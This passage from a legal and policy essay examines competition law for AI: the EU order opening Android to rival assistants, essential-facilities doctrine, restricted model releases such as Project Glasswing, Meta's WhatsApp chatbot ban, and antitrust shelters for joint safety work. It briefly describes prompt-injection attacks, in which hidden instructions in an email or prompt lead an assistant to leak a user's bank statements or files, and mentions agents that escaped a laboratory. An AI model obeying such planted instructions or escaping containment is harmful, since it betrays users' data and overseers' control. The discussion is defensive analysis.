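The last two are the strongest because they still work after the model has been fooled. They also make it harder for Google to favour Gemini, since a rule built into Android can apply to every assistant without anyone judging whether its developer is trustworthy.

However, the certification scheme does not cover live screen content, because that is part of ambient data, which is not one of the five restricted features. An uncertified assistant could therefore read the malicious email on Anna's screen if she had given it access. It could not use the restricted features to forward her statements, but it could still use the internet to leak what it had read. Certification also does not apply if Anna connects the assistant directly to her mailbox online, since that uses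 none of these Android features.

### Google's objections and the Commission's reply

Google criticized the decision on the day it appeared. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants already use Android's functions safely because phone makers help vet them, and that the decision gives outside apps powerful permissions without that check. Google also said the Commission had discounted extensive evidence of harm to users.

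The objection makes most sense for assistants that users install themselves. A phone maker can examine an assistant before building it into its phones, but not one that a customer downloads later. The certification scheme replaces some of this vetting for five features, but not for the live microphone and camera feed, where Google's complaint is stronger.

In response, the Commission pointed to the Act's integrity exception, EU data protection and cybersecurity law, and the user's right to refuse access. It also called the decision's safeguards "robust" in its announcement.

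Data protection law can punish a company that misuses Anna's messages, but it does little against a stranger who tricks an honest company's assistant. Relying on Anna's consent has a similar weakness, because she can decide whether she trusts the assistant's developer but cannot judge how well its model resists hidden instructions.

Apple (2026) made this point about consent in its response to the April draft, arguing that people cannot keep track of permanent permissions that interact across several apps. Apple proposed a trusted agent inside the operating system. A rival assistant would ask that agent to send an email, and the agent would check the request against what the user had asked for before carrying it out. In Anna's case, this check should show that she never asked to send anyone her bank statements.

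The idea is technically attractive, but the company that controls the operating system would also control the agent. If the agent took three seconds to approve each of a rival's requests while Gemini acted immediately, users would soon prefer Gemini. The Commission did not prescribe a technical design, so Google might be able to use such an agent if rivals' assistants performed as well through it as Gemini. Equal performance would be easiest to show if Gemini had to use the agent too.

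Apple also complained that the draft gave Google no way to stop bad actors from using its on-device models, for example in apps that make fake nude pictures. The final decision does not clearly address this complaint, because those models are not among the five restricted features. Apple has an interest in the outcome because it fears that the Commission will apply similar rules to iPhones.

Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a post on a technology blog that often defends Apple, called the decision "a recipe for disaster". It said rival assistants might copy private data to their servers and drain batteries by running constantly in the background. Those risks are plausible, but its claim that Google is barred from checking rival assistants is wrong for the five restricted features.

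Bologa (2026) takes a more useful position in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*. She wants regulators to test a gatekeeper's security claims and to be able to uphold or reject them, because a company's commercial interest in keeping rivals out does not prove that it invented the danger. She also wants them to examine the safeguards on the gatekeeper's own assistant. If Gemini may send Anna's email without asking her, Google should have to explain why a rival assistant may not.

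### The case for acting early

Scott Morton's main argument for the decision is that waiting could let rivals fall too far behind Gemini to catch up. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone loses them as customers. If Gemini is the only assistant that works well on Android, it will attract more users and learn more from them. She compares the situation with search, where authorities in Europe and the United States spent more than a decade trying to undo Google's dominance, largely without success.

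She wrote before the final decision and treats the draft's access rules as more certain than they turned out to be. A late or arbitrary certification scheme could recreate the disadvantage she describes. But AI assistants already compete strongly, as she acknowledges, so it is far from certain that Gemini would win the market without the decision. She argues that preventing a monopoly costs much less than breaking one up.

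She also expects the decision to attract AI companies and investment to Europe, because it guarantees the companies access to phones there. This part is less convincing, because a laboratory in San Francisco gets the same access as one in Paris and can benefit from having European users without opening an office in Europe.

Smaller developers may gain too. Nibeaudeau (2026), in *A big win for Android interoperability*, welcomed the decision on behalf of the Open Home Foundation, which supports the home-automation software Home Assistant. He had complained to the Commission that Google limited wake-word detection to Gemini. A project like his could use the wake word without certification but would need approval to operate other apps.

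Daring Fireball doubts that large AI companies will use the new access, because it exists only in the EU. It points out that Apple lets other companies use their own browser engines on iPhones in the EU, but none has done so. AI companies have more reason to use the Android access, since Android has far more users in Europe than the iPhone does, but the browser precedent shows that a legal right to access doesn't guarantee that companies will build products with it.

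The decision also does not cover iPhones. Apple said in June 2026 that the Digital Markets Act would delay the EU release of its new Siri, which relies on Google's Gemini models. Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate Apple's partnership with Google because it could give Google's models an advantage on both of Europe's main phone operating systems.

### Google goes to court

Alphabet and Google Ireland challenged the decision at the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 (Case T-639/26). They are asking the court to annul it in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert. Google also challenged the decision on search data. It said publicly that the two orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Its widely quoted warning of "irreversible harm" was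 about people's searches, according to *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026).

Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported that Google also argues Android is already open to other services. Android is open to ordinary apps, but the Commission's case concerns functions that those apps could not use.

Google could draw on legal arguments from Apple's response to the draft. Apple said that Article 6(7) covers only features that a gatekeeper already provides to its own services through the operating system, and that the Commission may not demand new functions or support for uses that the gatekeeper does not pursue itself. This argument could apply to wake words if Google had to build a way for several assistants to listen at once. The Commission could answer that equal access is of little use to a rival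 that can get it only by replacing Gemini.

Like Apple, Google must comply while its case is pending unless a court suspends the decision. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a suspension or a judgment. Apple's cases have run for more than a year, so Google may have to open Android in August 2027 before the court rules.

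## Essential facilities and the right to withhold a dangerous model

The Digital Markets Act opens Android but does not cover frontier models as such. If a laboratory refused to serve a company, that company would therefore have to rely on the older law against monopoly and abuse of dominance. Its obvious argument would be the essential facilities doctrine, under which a dominant firm may have to share an input that rivals need and cannot reproduce.

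US and EU law both generally let a company choose its customers. US courts have allowed very few exceptions since 2004, while the EU's Court of Justice widened one in 2025.

### Railways, telephones and ski passes

The doctrine grew out of *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railways had bought the bridges, ferry and terminals at St. Louis, where the river and the hills left other railways no practical route into the city. The Supreme Court let the group keep these facilities but made it admit other railways on reasonable terms. The owners were competitors acting together, which made the arrangement easier to condemn than one company's refusal to share its facilities.

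Later courts applied the idea to single companies. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a new long-distance telephone company could not reach its customers without AT&T's local lines. A federal appeals court required it to prove four things:

- A monopolist controls the essential facility.
- A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist denies the competitor its use.
- The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

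MCI succeeded because it could not practically run a second set of wires to every home. A laboratory would probably contest the last element, feasibility, by arguing that it cannot provide a dangerous model without endangering other people.

*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) concerned a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen. For years it had sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It ended the pass and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. The rival's share of Aspen's skiers fell from about 20% to 11%. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the rival because the company had turned away profitable sales and could not prove a business reason for doing so.

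The Court became much more sceptical in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which a customer complained that Verizon had given competing telephone companies poor connections to its network. The Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and noted that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine, though it did not reject it. It reasoned that forced sharing discourages investment, makes judges regulate prices and can help competitors collude.

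The federal appeals court that covers California now finds a duty to deal only if the company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, its only conceivable reason was to profit later from excluding competitors, and it already sells the product to similar customers. A laboratory with a plausible security reason for withholding a model would therefore probably win in the United States, even if a judge suspected that it also welcomed the harm to a rival.

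### Newspapers, servers and car screens

EU law developed its own exceptions. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters had refused to license their television listings to a weekly guide. The Court of Justice ruled against them on four conditions, which Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Android Auto* (2025) sets out: the listings were indispensable, and the refusal had no objective justification, was likely to eliminate all competition in a secondary market, and prevented a new product for which there was demand.

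*Bronner* (1998) turned this into a demanding general test. A small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a much larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court said that the network had to be indispensable, the refusal had to be likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, and the publisher had to have no objective justification for refusing. The network was not indispensable, because the newspaper could sell through shops and by post. The newspaper also had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a paper as large as the publisher's own, so being too small to afford one did not help.

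In *Microsoft* (2007), a lower EU court applied the conditions less strictly. Microsoft had withheld the technical information that rival server software needed to work properly with Windows. The court accepted that a refusal could be abusive if it threatened effective competition and limited technical development, even if a few rivals survived in niches and the refusal blocked no identifiable new product. Microsoft argued that disclosure would reduce its incentive to innovate, but the court found the argument too vague.

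The case over Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen, went further. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel asked Google to make Android Auto work with JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations. Google replied that it accepted only media and messaging apps. Enel pointed out that Android Auto already ran Google's own Maps and Waze, which were neither, according to *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*. Google then cited drivers' safety. Italy's competition authority rejected this argument and fined Google €102 million. It found that JuicePass created no more risk than Google Maps, and that Google could have managed any risk.

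Google argued on appeal that Enel did not need Android Auto, since drivers were already using the app on their phones. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). It held that refusing access to a platform that is not indispensable can still be abusive if the dominant company developed the platform "with a view to enabling third-parties to use it" and access makes the app more attractive to consumers. A company that built a platform for outsiders planned to deal with them, so a duty to deal interferes less with its property and its reasons to invest.

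The Court also allowed a dominant company to refuse if the connection would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it is technically impossible. Otherwise the company must build the connection within a reasonable time, and it may charge an appropriate price. A company that refuses must prove its justification, according to Luther's *ECJ facilitates enforcement of claims of app providers against dominant platforms*. In October 2025 Italy's highest administrative court found that Google had no real justification for its refusal, but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

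Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. *A Landmark Judgment* would confine it to digital platforms, because forcing a company to deal with someone it has never served is a serious intrusion. Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, in Chillin'Competition's *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (III)* (2025), thinks it applies to every sector. On his reading, a company that opens an asset for one use also loses the protection of the indispensability test for every other use. An authority still needs "tangible evidence" that the refusal can harm competition, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt.

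### Which parts of AI could qualify

*On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) mapped relationships among 25 companies that design chips, make them, rent out computing power or train models. Much of the concentration came from companies' own growth, and less from acquisitions. Laboratories had formed partnerships with cloud companies largely to secure computing power.

The table roughly estimates how an access claim for each input would fare. Every claim would also require proof that the owner is dominant.

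| Input | Can a rival reproduce or replace it? | Prospects of an access claim | Main safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and the machines that make them | Very hard at the frontier; only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines | Best on indispensability, but the makers already sell to many customers, so disputes would concern price and priority | Buyers can train dangerous models, and export law limits some sales |
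| Cloud computing | Yes, from several large providers, though capacity can run short | Weak in the US; better in the EU, because providers built their clouds for outsiders | The provider may not know what a customer is training |
| Data | Depends on the data; public text is easy to collect, records of users' behaviour are not | Plausible for data that only a dominant service can gather | Privacy |
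| A model's interface | Usually, if a competing model is only a few months behind | Weak in the US; stronger in the EU if the laboratory sells access widely | Misuse, which the laboratory can monitor and stop |
| A model's weights | At great cost, as several laboratories have shown | Weak everywhere if the laboratory has never shared them | Nobody can recall a copy |

A frontier model fits the essential facilities doctrine less well than the bridges at St. Louis did, because a rival may have an equivalent within months. Refusing access might still do harm in the meantime, but a case that takes three years could end with an order to share a model that nobody wants any more. Chips fit the doctrine better, because a laboratory that cannot buy them has no substitute, and building a chip factory takes years even for companies that know how.

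### Equal terms for chips and clouds

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for access rules in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe AI as a stack, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications, and find that a few companies control the lower layers. They borrow remedies from the regulation of railways, telephones and electricity. Companies in a concentrated layer would have to serve all customers on equal terms, and lawmakers could separate them from businesses that compete with those customers.

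Suppose a cloud company supplies its own laboratory with computing power for $1 billion and charges an independent laboratory $1.3 billion for the same amount. The independent laboratory has to raise another $300 million to build an equally good model. If it cannot, it may have to accept an investment from the cloud company, which would make it less independent. A non-discrimination rule would address this by requiring the cloud company to charge both laboratories the same price. Having a regulator set the terms would also address part of the Supreme Court's concern in *Trinko* about judges setting them.

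Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that there is little reason to intervene this early. Developers usually work with several platforms, so no single one can easily shut them out, and leading technology companies have often lost their lead quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did. His article deals mainly with investments and partnerships, but developers' use of several platforms also weakens the case for treating any one cloud as essential. This argument is weaker for chips, because some production steps have a single supplier.

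Access rules aim to bring more laboratories to the frontier, but this may speed up the race between them. Aguirre notes that a more concentrated industry might find it easier to set common standards, but warns that concentration also makes collusion easier.

Equal terms can include safety conditions. American railways must carry chlorine for shippers who ask, but the tank cars have to meet federal rules. A cloud company could likewise be required to serve every laboratory at the same price while checking each customer's identity and refusing anyone who fails a security standard. This works less well for model weights, because a laboratory cannot take back a copy once it has shared one.

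### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, but withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a head start for the defenders of critical software. Its partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft.

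Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners with access, about 50 in all, found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In June the company extended the programme to roughly 150 more organisations, which had to meet its conditions before joining.

Anthropic later turned selection into something closer to a standing approval system. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the release of one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A firm that Anthropic turns down can therefore still use the model for most purposes, but not for some of the work a security business depends on.

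Madhavi Singh, deputy director of an antitrust project at Yale, criticised Glasswing soon after it began. She argued that it was clearly concerted action under section 1 of the Sherman Act and that courts might treat the exclusion of outsiders as a concerted refusal to deal, which can be illegal per se. Glasswing included CrowdStrike and let Google use the model to secure its browser, but it left out smaller security firms and browser makers, as well as OpenAI, Meta and Oracle. It was unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. Singh also worried about what 40 powerful firms might tell one another in private, a concern that falls under the ordinary rules on information exchange.

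Whether the exclusion was concerted depends on who chose the partners. If Anthropic alone chose them, it was a supplier picking its customers, and its contracts with them do not make the exclusion a boycott. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court limited the per se rule for boycotts to agreements between direct competitors. Singh's argument would be much stronger if CrowdStrike and other security firms had asked Anthropic to keep their rivals out, or if partners voted on new members, but she gives no evidence of either.

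Even an exclusion by competitors is not always illegal per se. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member. The Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule without proof that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competition. Mythos Preview may have been essential in this sense in April 2026, if nothing else could find the same flaws, but it would have become less so each time a competing laboratory caught up.

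The main answer to Singh is that open access would have helped attackers. Suppose a model finds a flaw in an operating system on the day of the model's release, and the system's maker needs 30 days to write and distribute a repair. If everyone has the model, criminals can find the same flaw and use it for a month. If only the maker and vetted defenders have it, they can finish the repair before criminals start looking. The 10,000 flaws suggest that the danger was real, which counts against the critics Singh mentions who called the secrecy a marketing gimmick. She is right, though, that laboratories have raised false alarms before. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, and the large-scale harm it feared did not follow when it released the model.

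The argument about attackers justifies a delay but does not explain why a small browser maker should be excluded in the meantime. The small maker's users need repairs as much as Google's do and will be more exposed when the model becomes public. Anthropic could reduce that unfairness without sharing the model more widely, for instance by scanning excluded companies' code for them. The June expansion also helped, because a programme with 200 members is harder to describe as a private club than one with 50. Singh suggested that Anthropic ask the Justice Department to review the arrangement, including how long the exclusivity would last.

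### A security firm that is turned away

Alder and Birch are imaginary firms that search hospitals' software for flaws. A laboratory offers a powerful model only to approved users. It approves Birch and rejects Alder in a one-line email. Six months later, 12 of Alder's 60 hospital clients have moved to Birch, and several say they moved because Birch has access to the model.

A US lawyer would first ask why the laboratory refused Alder. If Birch asked it to, there may be an agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act, but courts judge such agreements between a supplier and a customer under the rule of reason. If Birch and three other security firms made the demand together, Alder could allege a boycott by its competitors, which a court might treat as illegal per se. If the laboratory decided by itself, Alder can sue only under section 2.

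A Section 2 claim would be difficult for Alder to win. Courts rarely find monopoly power when a company has less than half of the market, and another laboratory may sell a model that is nearly as good. The *MCI* test also concerns a monopolist that refuses a competitor. If the laboratory sells no security services, Alder is a disappointed customer, not a competitor, and the laboratory gains nothing obvious if Birch wins. Unlike the ski company in *Aspen*, the laboratory did not end an earlier arrangement, because Alder has never had access.

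Alder's case would be slightly stronger if the laboratory had supplied it for two years, then stopped the week it launched its own scanning service. Those facts would be much closer to *Aspen*. But the laboratory could still win by showing a genuine security concern, such as a break-in at Alder, because excluding a competitor would then not be its only conceivable reason for stopping.

Alder would have a better chance in the EU, if the laboratory is dominant. Courts there usually presume dominance at a stable market share of 50% or more. Because the laboratory sells access to outside companies, Alder would argue that the laboratory developed the model for third parties and that *Android Auto* applies. Alder would not have to prove that it cannot survive without the model. Its 12 lost clients would be useful evidence of harm, especially if hospitals confirmed why they left.

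The laboratory would reply that it opened the model only to a few vetted defenders. The Court of Justice has not decided what counts as open to third parties in such a case. Ashurst, a law firm, also notes that the company asking for access and the dominant company must be at least potential competitors. If the laboratory has no plans to sell security services, Alder would have a better claim under a different part of Article 102, which forbids a dominant company from treating equivalent customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage. Alder would then need to show that it and Birch were equivalent, and that the difference in treatment could distort competition between them.

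In *Android Auto*, the Court mentioned the security of the platform as a justification for refusing access, but a criminal who uses a laboratory's model to break into a hospital's computers does not damage the model. Ashurst reads the Court's list of justifications as closed, which would make the laboratory's refusal hard to justify. That reading is probably too strict for a dangerous model, because the Court was dealing with an app on a car screen, and EU law has long recognised objective justification in broader terms. A judge seems unlikely to order a laboratory to supply people who would probably use the model for hacking.

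The older *Hilti* case should worry the laboratory more. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, had made it hard for customers to use other companies' nails, which it claimed were unsafe. An EU court rejected this defence in 1991. It reasoned that Britain had laws on dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, that Hilti had not asked those authorities to act, and that it was not a dominant company's job to drive products it considered dangerous off the market. The laboratory could answer that it is restricting its own product and has no view on Alder's, and that no public authority yet decides who may use such a model. But *Hilti* is a good reason for it to consult a government institute before it refuses anyone.

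### What makes a safety reason believable

Alder's case would probably depend on how the laboratory reached its decision. Suppose it had published ten security requirements and approved any firm that met at least eight. The refusal would be easy to defend if Alder met five and Birch nine, but the laboratory would have almost no defence if Alder met nine and Birch seven, however dangerous the model is. Google lost its safety argument in Italy for much the same reason, because it accepted in its own app the risk it complained of in Enel's.

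| Fact | How it supports a safety justification | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Alder can see what it must do, and a court can check whether it did | Requirements that measure a firm's size or spending instead of its security |
| Equal treatment | Similar firms get the same answer, including the laboratory's own security team | Exceptions for investors and large customers |
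| Independent review | Someone with no stake in the market confirms the danger and the decision | A reviewer who sells services to approved firms |
| Appeal | The laboratory can correct mistakes before they cost a firm its clients | An appeal that takes longer than the model stays useful |
| End date | The restriction lasts only as long as the danger does | Automatic renewal after competitors have released similar models |

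The law does not explicitly require any of these, and some have drawbacks. Detailed criteria help honest firms prepare, but a criminal could use them to set up a convincing front company. A laboratory could publish its requirements but keep its fraud checks secret. An end date is also hard to set, because nobody knows in April how many flaws will remain in October. Regular review would be more sensible. Every three months, the laboratory would have to show that the risk still justified the restriction, or lift it.

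The laboratory should also consider milder measures than refusal. It could give Alder access on a monitored system, limit use to software whose owner has given permission, and block attempts to write a working attack. This resembles the duty in *Android Auto* to develop a connection if a safe one is possible, and the laboratory could charge for the extra work. If Alder rejected those terms and insisted on unmonitored access, its case would look much weaker.

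### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

A dispute over Meta's WhatsApp is testing how far European access duties extend to AI. AI companies had offered their assistants to WhatsApp users through an interface that businesses use to message customers. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced terms that banned general-purpose assistants from the interface, leaving Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp. The ban affected ChatGPT and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

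Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built its own assistant into WhatsApp, and in November it widened the case to cover the ban. On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms because the conduct might cause "serious and irreparable harm" while the investigation continued (AGCM, 2025). The European Commission had opened its own case earlier that month.

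In March 2026 Meta let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, and in May it offered them a free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission found that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the order as provisional, based on what appears "at first sight" to be an abuse. The Commission has had the power to issue such orders since 2004 and had used it only once before, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

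Meta objected that the order lets OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The objection has some legal support, because *Android Auto* allows a dominant company to charge an appropriate price. But Meta did not charge these companies before October 2025, and an order meant to preserve competition during an investigation naturally restores the earlier terms. The final decision could still allow a reasonable fee.

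The case fits *Android Auto* well. The Commission called the interface an infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", and Meta withdrew access that rivals already had. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* agrees that a withdrawal is easier to condemn than a first refusal, but expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to the assistants. The Commission would find that hard to prove, since people can open ChatGPT in its own app, but it should not have to prove it if *Android Auto* applies.

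The law firm also explains why the Commission did not use the Digital Markets Act, although Meta is a gatekeeper for WhatsApp. The Act requires gatekeepers to open their messaging services only to other messaging services, and an AI assistant is not one. The Commission used Article 102 instead, but eight months passed between the ban and the order, which is slow by the standards of AI.

Meta appealed the Commission's provisional order to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. In 2001 the court suspended another provisional order, against the data company IMS Health, within months of its issue, and the Commission later withdrew it. In October 2026 the Commission published the full text of the Meta order, which can last up to three years. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission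 rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. By early December no judgment on the appeal or final decision in the investigation had been publicly reported.

Meta relied on the strain on its systems and did not claim that rival assistants were dangerous, so the case will do little to clarify security as a defence. But if a dominant laboratory sold a model widely, discovered a year later that it helped people break into power stations, and limited it to approved users, the customers it cut off could ask for the kind of order that Meta received. The laboratory would need its evidence of danger ready at once, because an order could come long before a court had fully examined the risk.

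### Models that nobody outside may use

A laboratory can avoid most of these disputes by keeping a model to itself. Laboratories already do this for some time before release, and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 were found using unreleased models.

US law gives rivals very little basis for demanding access to a model that a laboratory uses only internally. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court stressed that the services Verizon's competitors wanted were not sold to the public at all, unlike the lift tickets in *Aspen Skiing*. Likewise, a laboratory that has never sold its model has no earlier arrangement to end and no similar customers to compare with the rival it refuses.

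In the EU, the strict *Bronner* test still applies to assets a company created solely for its own use, as Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) explains. A rival would have to show that it could not compete without the model and that nobody could realistically build another. Both conditions are unlikely to be met while several laboratories are within months of each other. They could plausibly be met if one laboratory used its internal model to improve the next, pulled so far ahead that no one could catch up, and then used its lead to dominate other markets, such as drug design or computer security. The legal claim for access would then be strongest for the model whose release might be most dangerous. A court could order the laboratory to sell some of the model's results, such as reports on flaws in a customer's software, without requiring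 it to hand over the model.

Some cases between an internal model and a restricted release are unclear. A laboratory that lets a government institute test a model has probably not opened it to third parties, because the institute does not build a business on it. If the laboratory sells a security service that runs on the model, outsiders benefit from the model but never control it, and a competing security firm might ask for the same input. A programme like Glasswing comes closer to opening the model to third parties, because the partners use it on their own products.

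If Ibáñez Colomo's reading of *Android Auto* is right, a dominant laboratory that shares a model with 50 defenders gives up a protection it would have kept by sharing with nobody. Bird & Bird's *Android Auto* warns that platform companies in general may open less if opening a little can oblige them to open more. That incentive is unfortunate for safety, because a model that stays inside a laboratory finds no flaws in hospitals' software and is not necessarily secure, as OpenAI's escaped agents showed. The Court of Justice could remove much of the problem by treating access for a limited safety purpose differently from a platform built for business, but no case has yet required it to decide whether to do so.

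## Existing legal protections and the agency guidance being rewritten

A laboratory can withhold a dangerous model without anyone's permission, but it needs legal protection to work with its rivals. US law already offers several kinds. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that frontier laboratories have more room for joint safety work than one would assume from the debate over an antitrust waiver.

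Suppose three laboratories plan to warn one another about jailbreaks within a day of finding them, run joint tests on unreleased models, and train nothing larger than their current models until April. Existing law can protect the warnings and the tests fairly well, but it offers very little protection for the pause on training larger models unless a government orders the pause.

### Asking the agencies first

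The laboratories could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, but only before they started the conduct they wanted reviewed. The Department may say that it does not currently intend to sue, that it might sue, or that it declines to answer. It can change its position later, although its regulations state that it has never prosecuted a company that disclosed everything and received a favourable letter.

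The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. The commissioners answer new or important questions themselves and leave others to their staff, whose opinions do not bind the commissioners. If the commissioners withdraw an opinion, they will not pursue a company that gave them the full facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and promptly stops the conduct.

The agencies can answer much faster than they usually do. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The Justice Department cleared five distributors of medical supplies that April. In July it cleared six drug companies to compare factories that could make antibody treatments, without discussing prices.

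A permanent warning system also has a useful precedent. In 2014 the Department approved a platform where companies could anonymously share reports of cyberattacks.

A favourable letter for the halt in training seems very unlikely. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September 2026 that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration saw the companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to keep competitors out. Officials sounded more open about other safety work. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that one official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them. A request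 for a letter would be a good way to give enforcers those details.

Even a favourable letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The *Buist* subscribers could have sued the laboratories over a plan that the Justice Department had approved.

### Registering a joint research project

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection against private plaintiffs too. Congress passed the original version in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) recommends the Act as a model for new AI guidance.

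Courts must judge a covered project under the rule of reason in both state and federal antitrust cases. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who later sues can recover only actual losses. For a loss of $100 million, the partners would owe $100 million plus interest and legal costs, instead of the $300 million they might otherwise owe. The project doesn't need approval, but the government publishes a notice naming the participants.

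This law covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so the joint tests fit it well. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has registered under it. Just Security objects that AI safety work is often too informal for a written contract and a filing. That is true of a call between two engineers, but laboratories that give each other access to unreleased models will want a contract anyway, if only to protect their secrets.

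The halt in training does not qualify for the Act's protection, which excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to stop them from misusing each other's proprietary information. The laboratories could therefore promise not to build products from what they learned in the tests, but an added promise to train nothing larger until April would remain exposed to the per se rule and treble damages.

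In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that write voluntary standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. The extension protects the organisation but not the companies whose employees sit on its committees. In the plastic electrical conduit case, for example, the extension could have helped the fire-safety association, but the steel company that packed the meeting would still have faced treble damages.

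### Warnings about cyberattacks

The two agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They left this statement in force when they withdrew other guidance in 2024 (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026).

Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange threat information or help one another against attacks for cybersecurity purposes. This protects them from both private suits and agency enforcement, and they do not need approval. The Act does not permit price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans.

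The Act probably covers a warning about a jailbreak that attacks a computer system, such as a prompt that makes an assistant send its user's files to a stranger, but probably not one about a prompt that only produces instructions for growing a pathogen. It also may not cover warnings about distillation, because it excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer service's terms, and a company may be able to distil a model through ordinary paid accounts.

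In early December 2026, the Act was due to expire on 11 December. Congress first let it lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). That extension ended on 30 January 2026, and the president signed another four days later, according to the law firm's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*. A further stopgap set the December expiry date. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protection to last until 2035, reports DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

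Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected if the Act lapses again. But a lawyer would hesitate to base a permanent exchange of warnings on a law that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors. The president or a delegate must first find that conditions exist that may directly threaten national defence or preparedness. Government officials then run the negotiations. The attorney general must consult the FTC's chair and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

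A company has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones, if it proves that it stayed within the terms of an approved agreement. An agreement lasts up to five years and can be renewed. This part of the Act is permanent, although Congress has to renew many of the Act's other powers.

The government used such an agreement in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. President Trump made a new finding on 11 June 2026, citing limited capacity and supply chains (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). Michael Cadenazzi, a Pentagon official, said voluntary agreements would let defence suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

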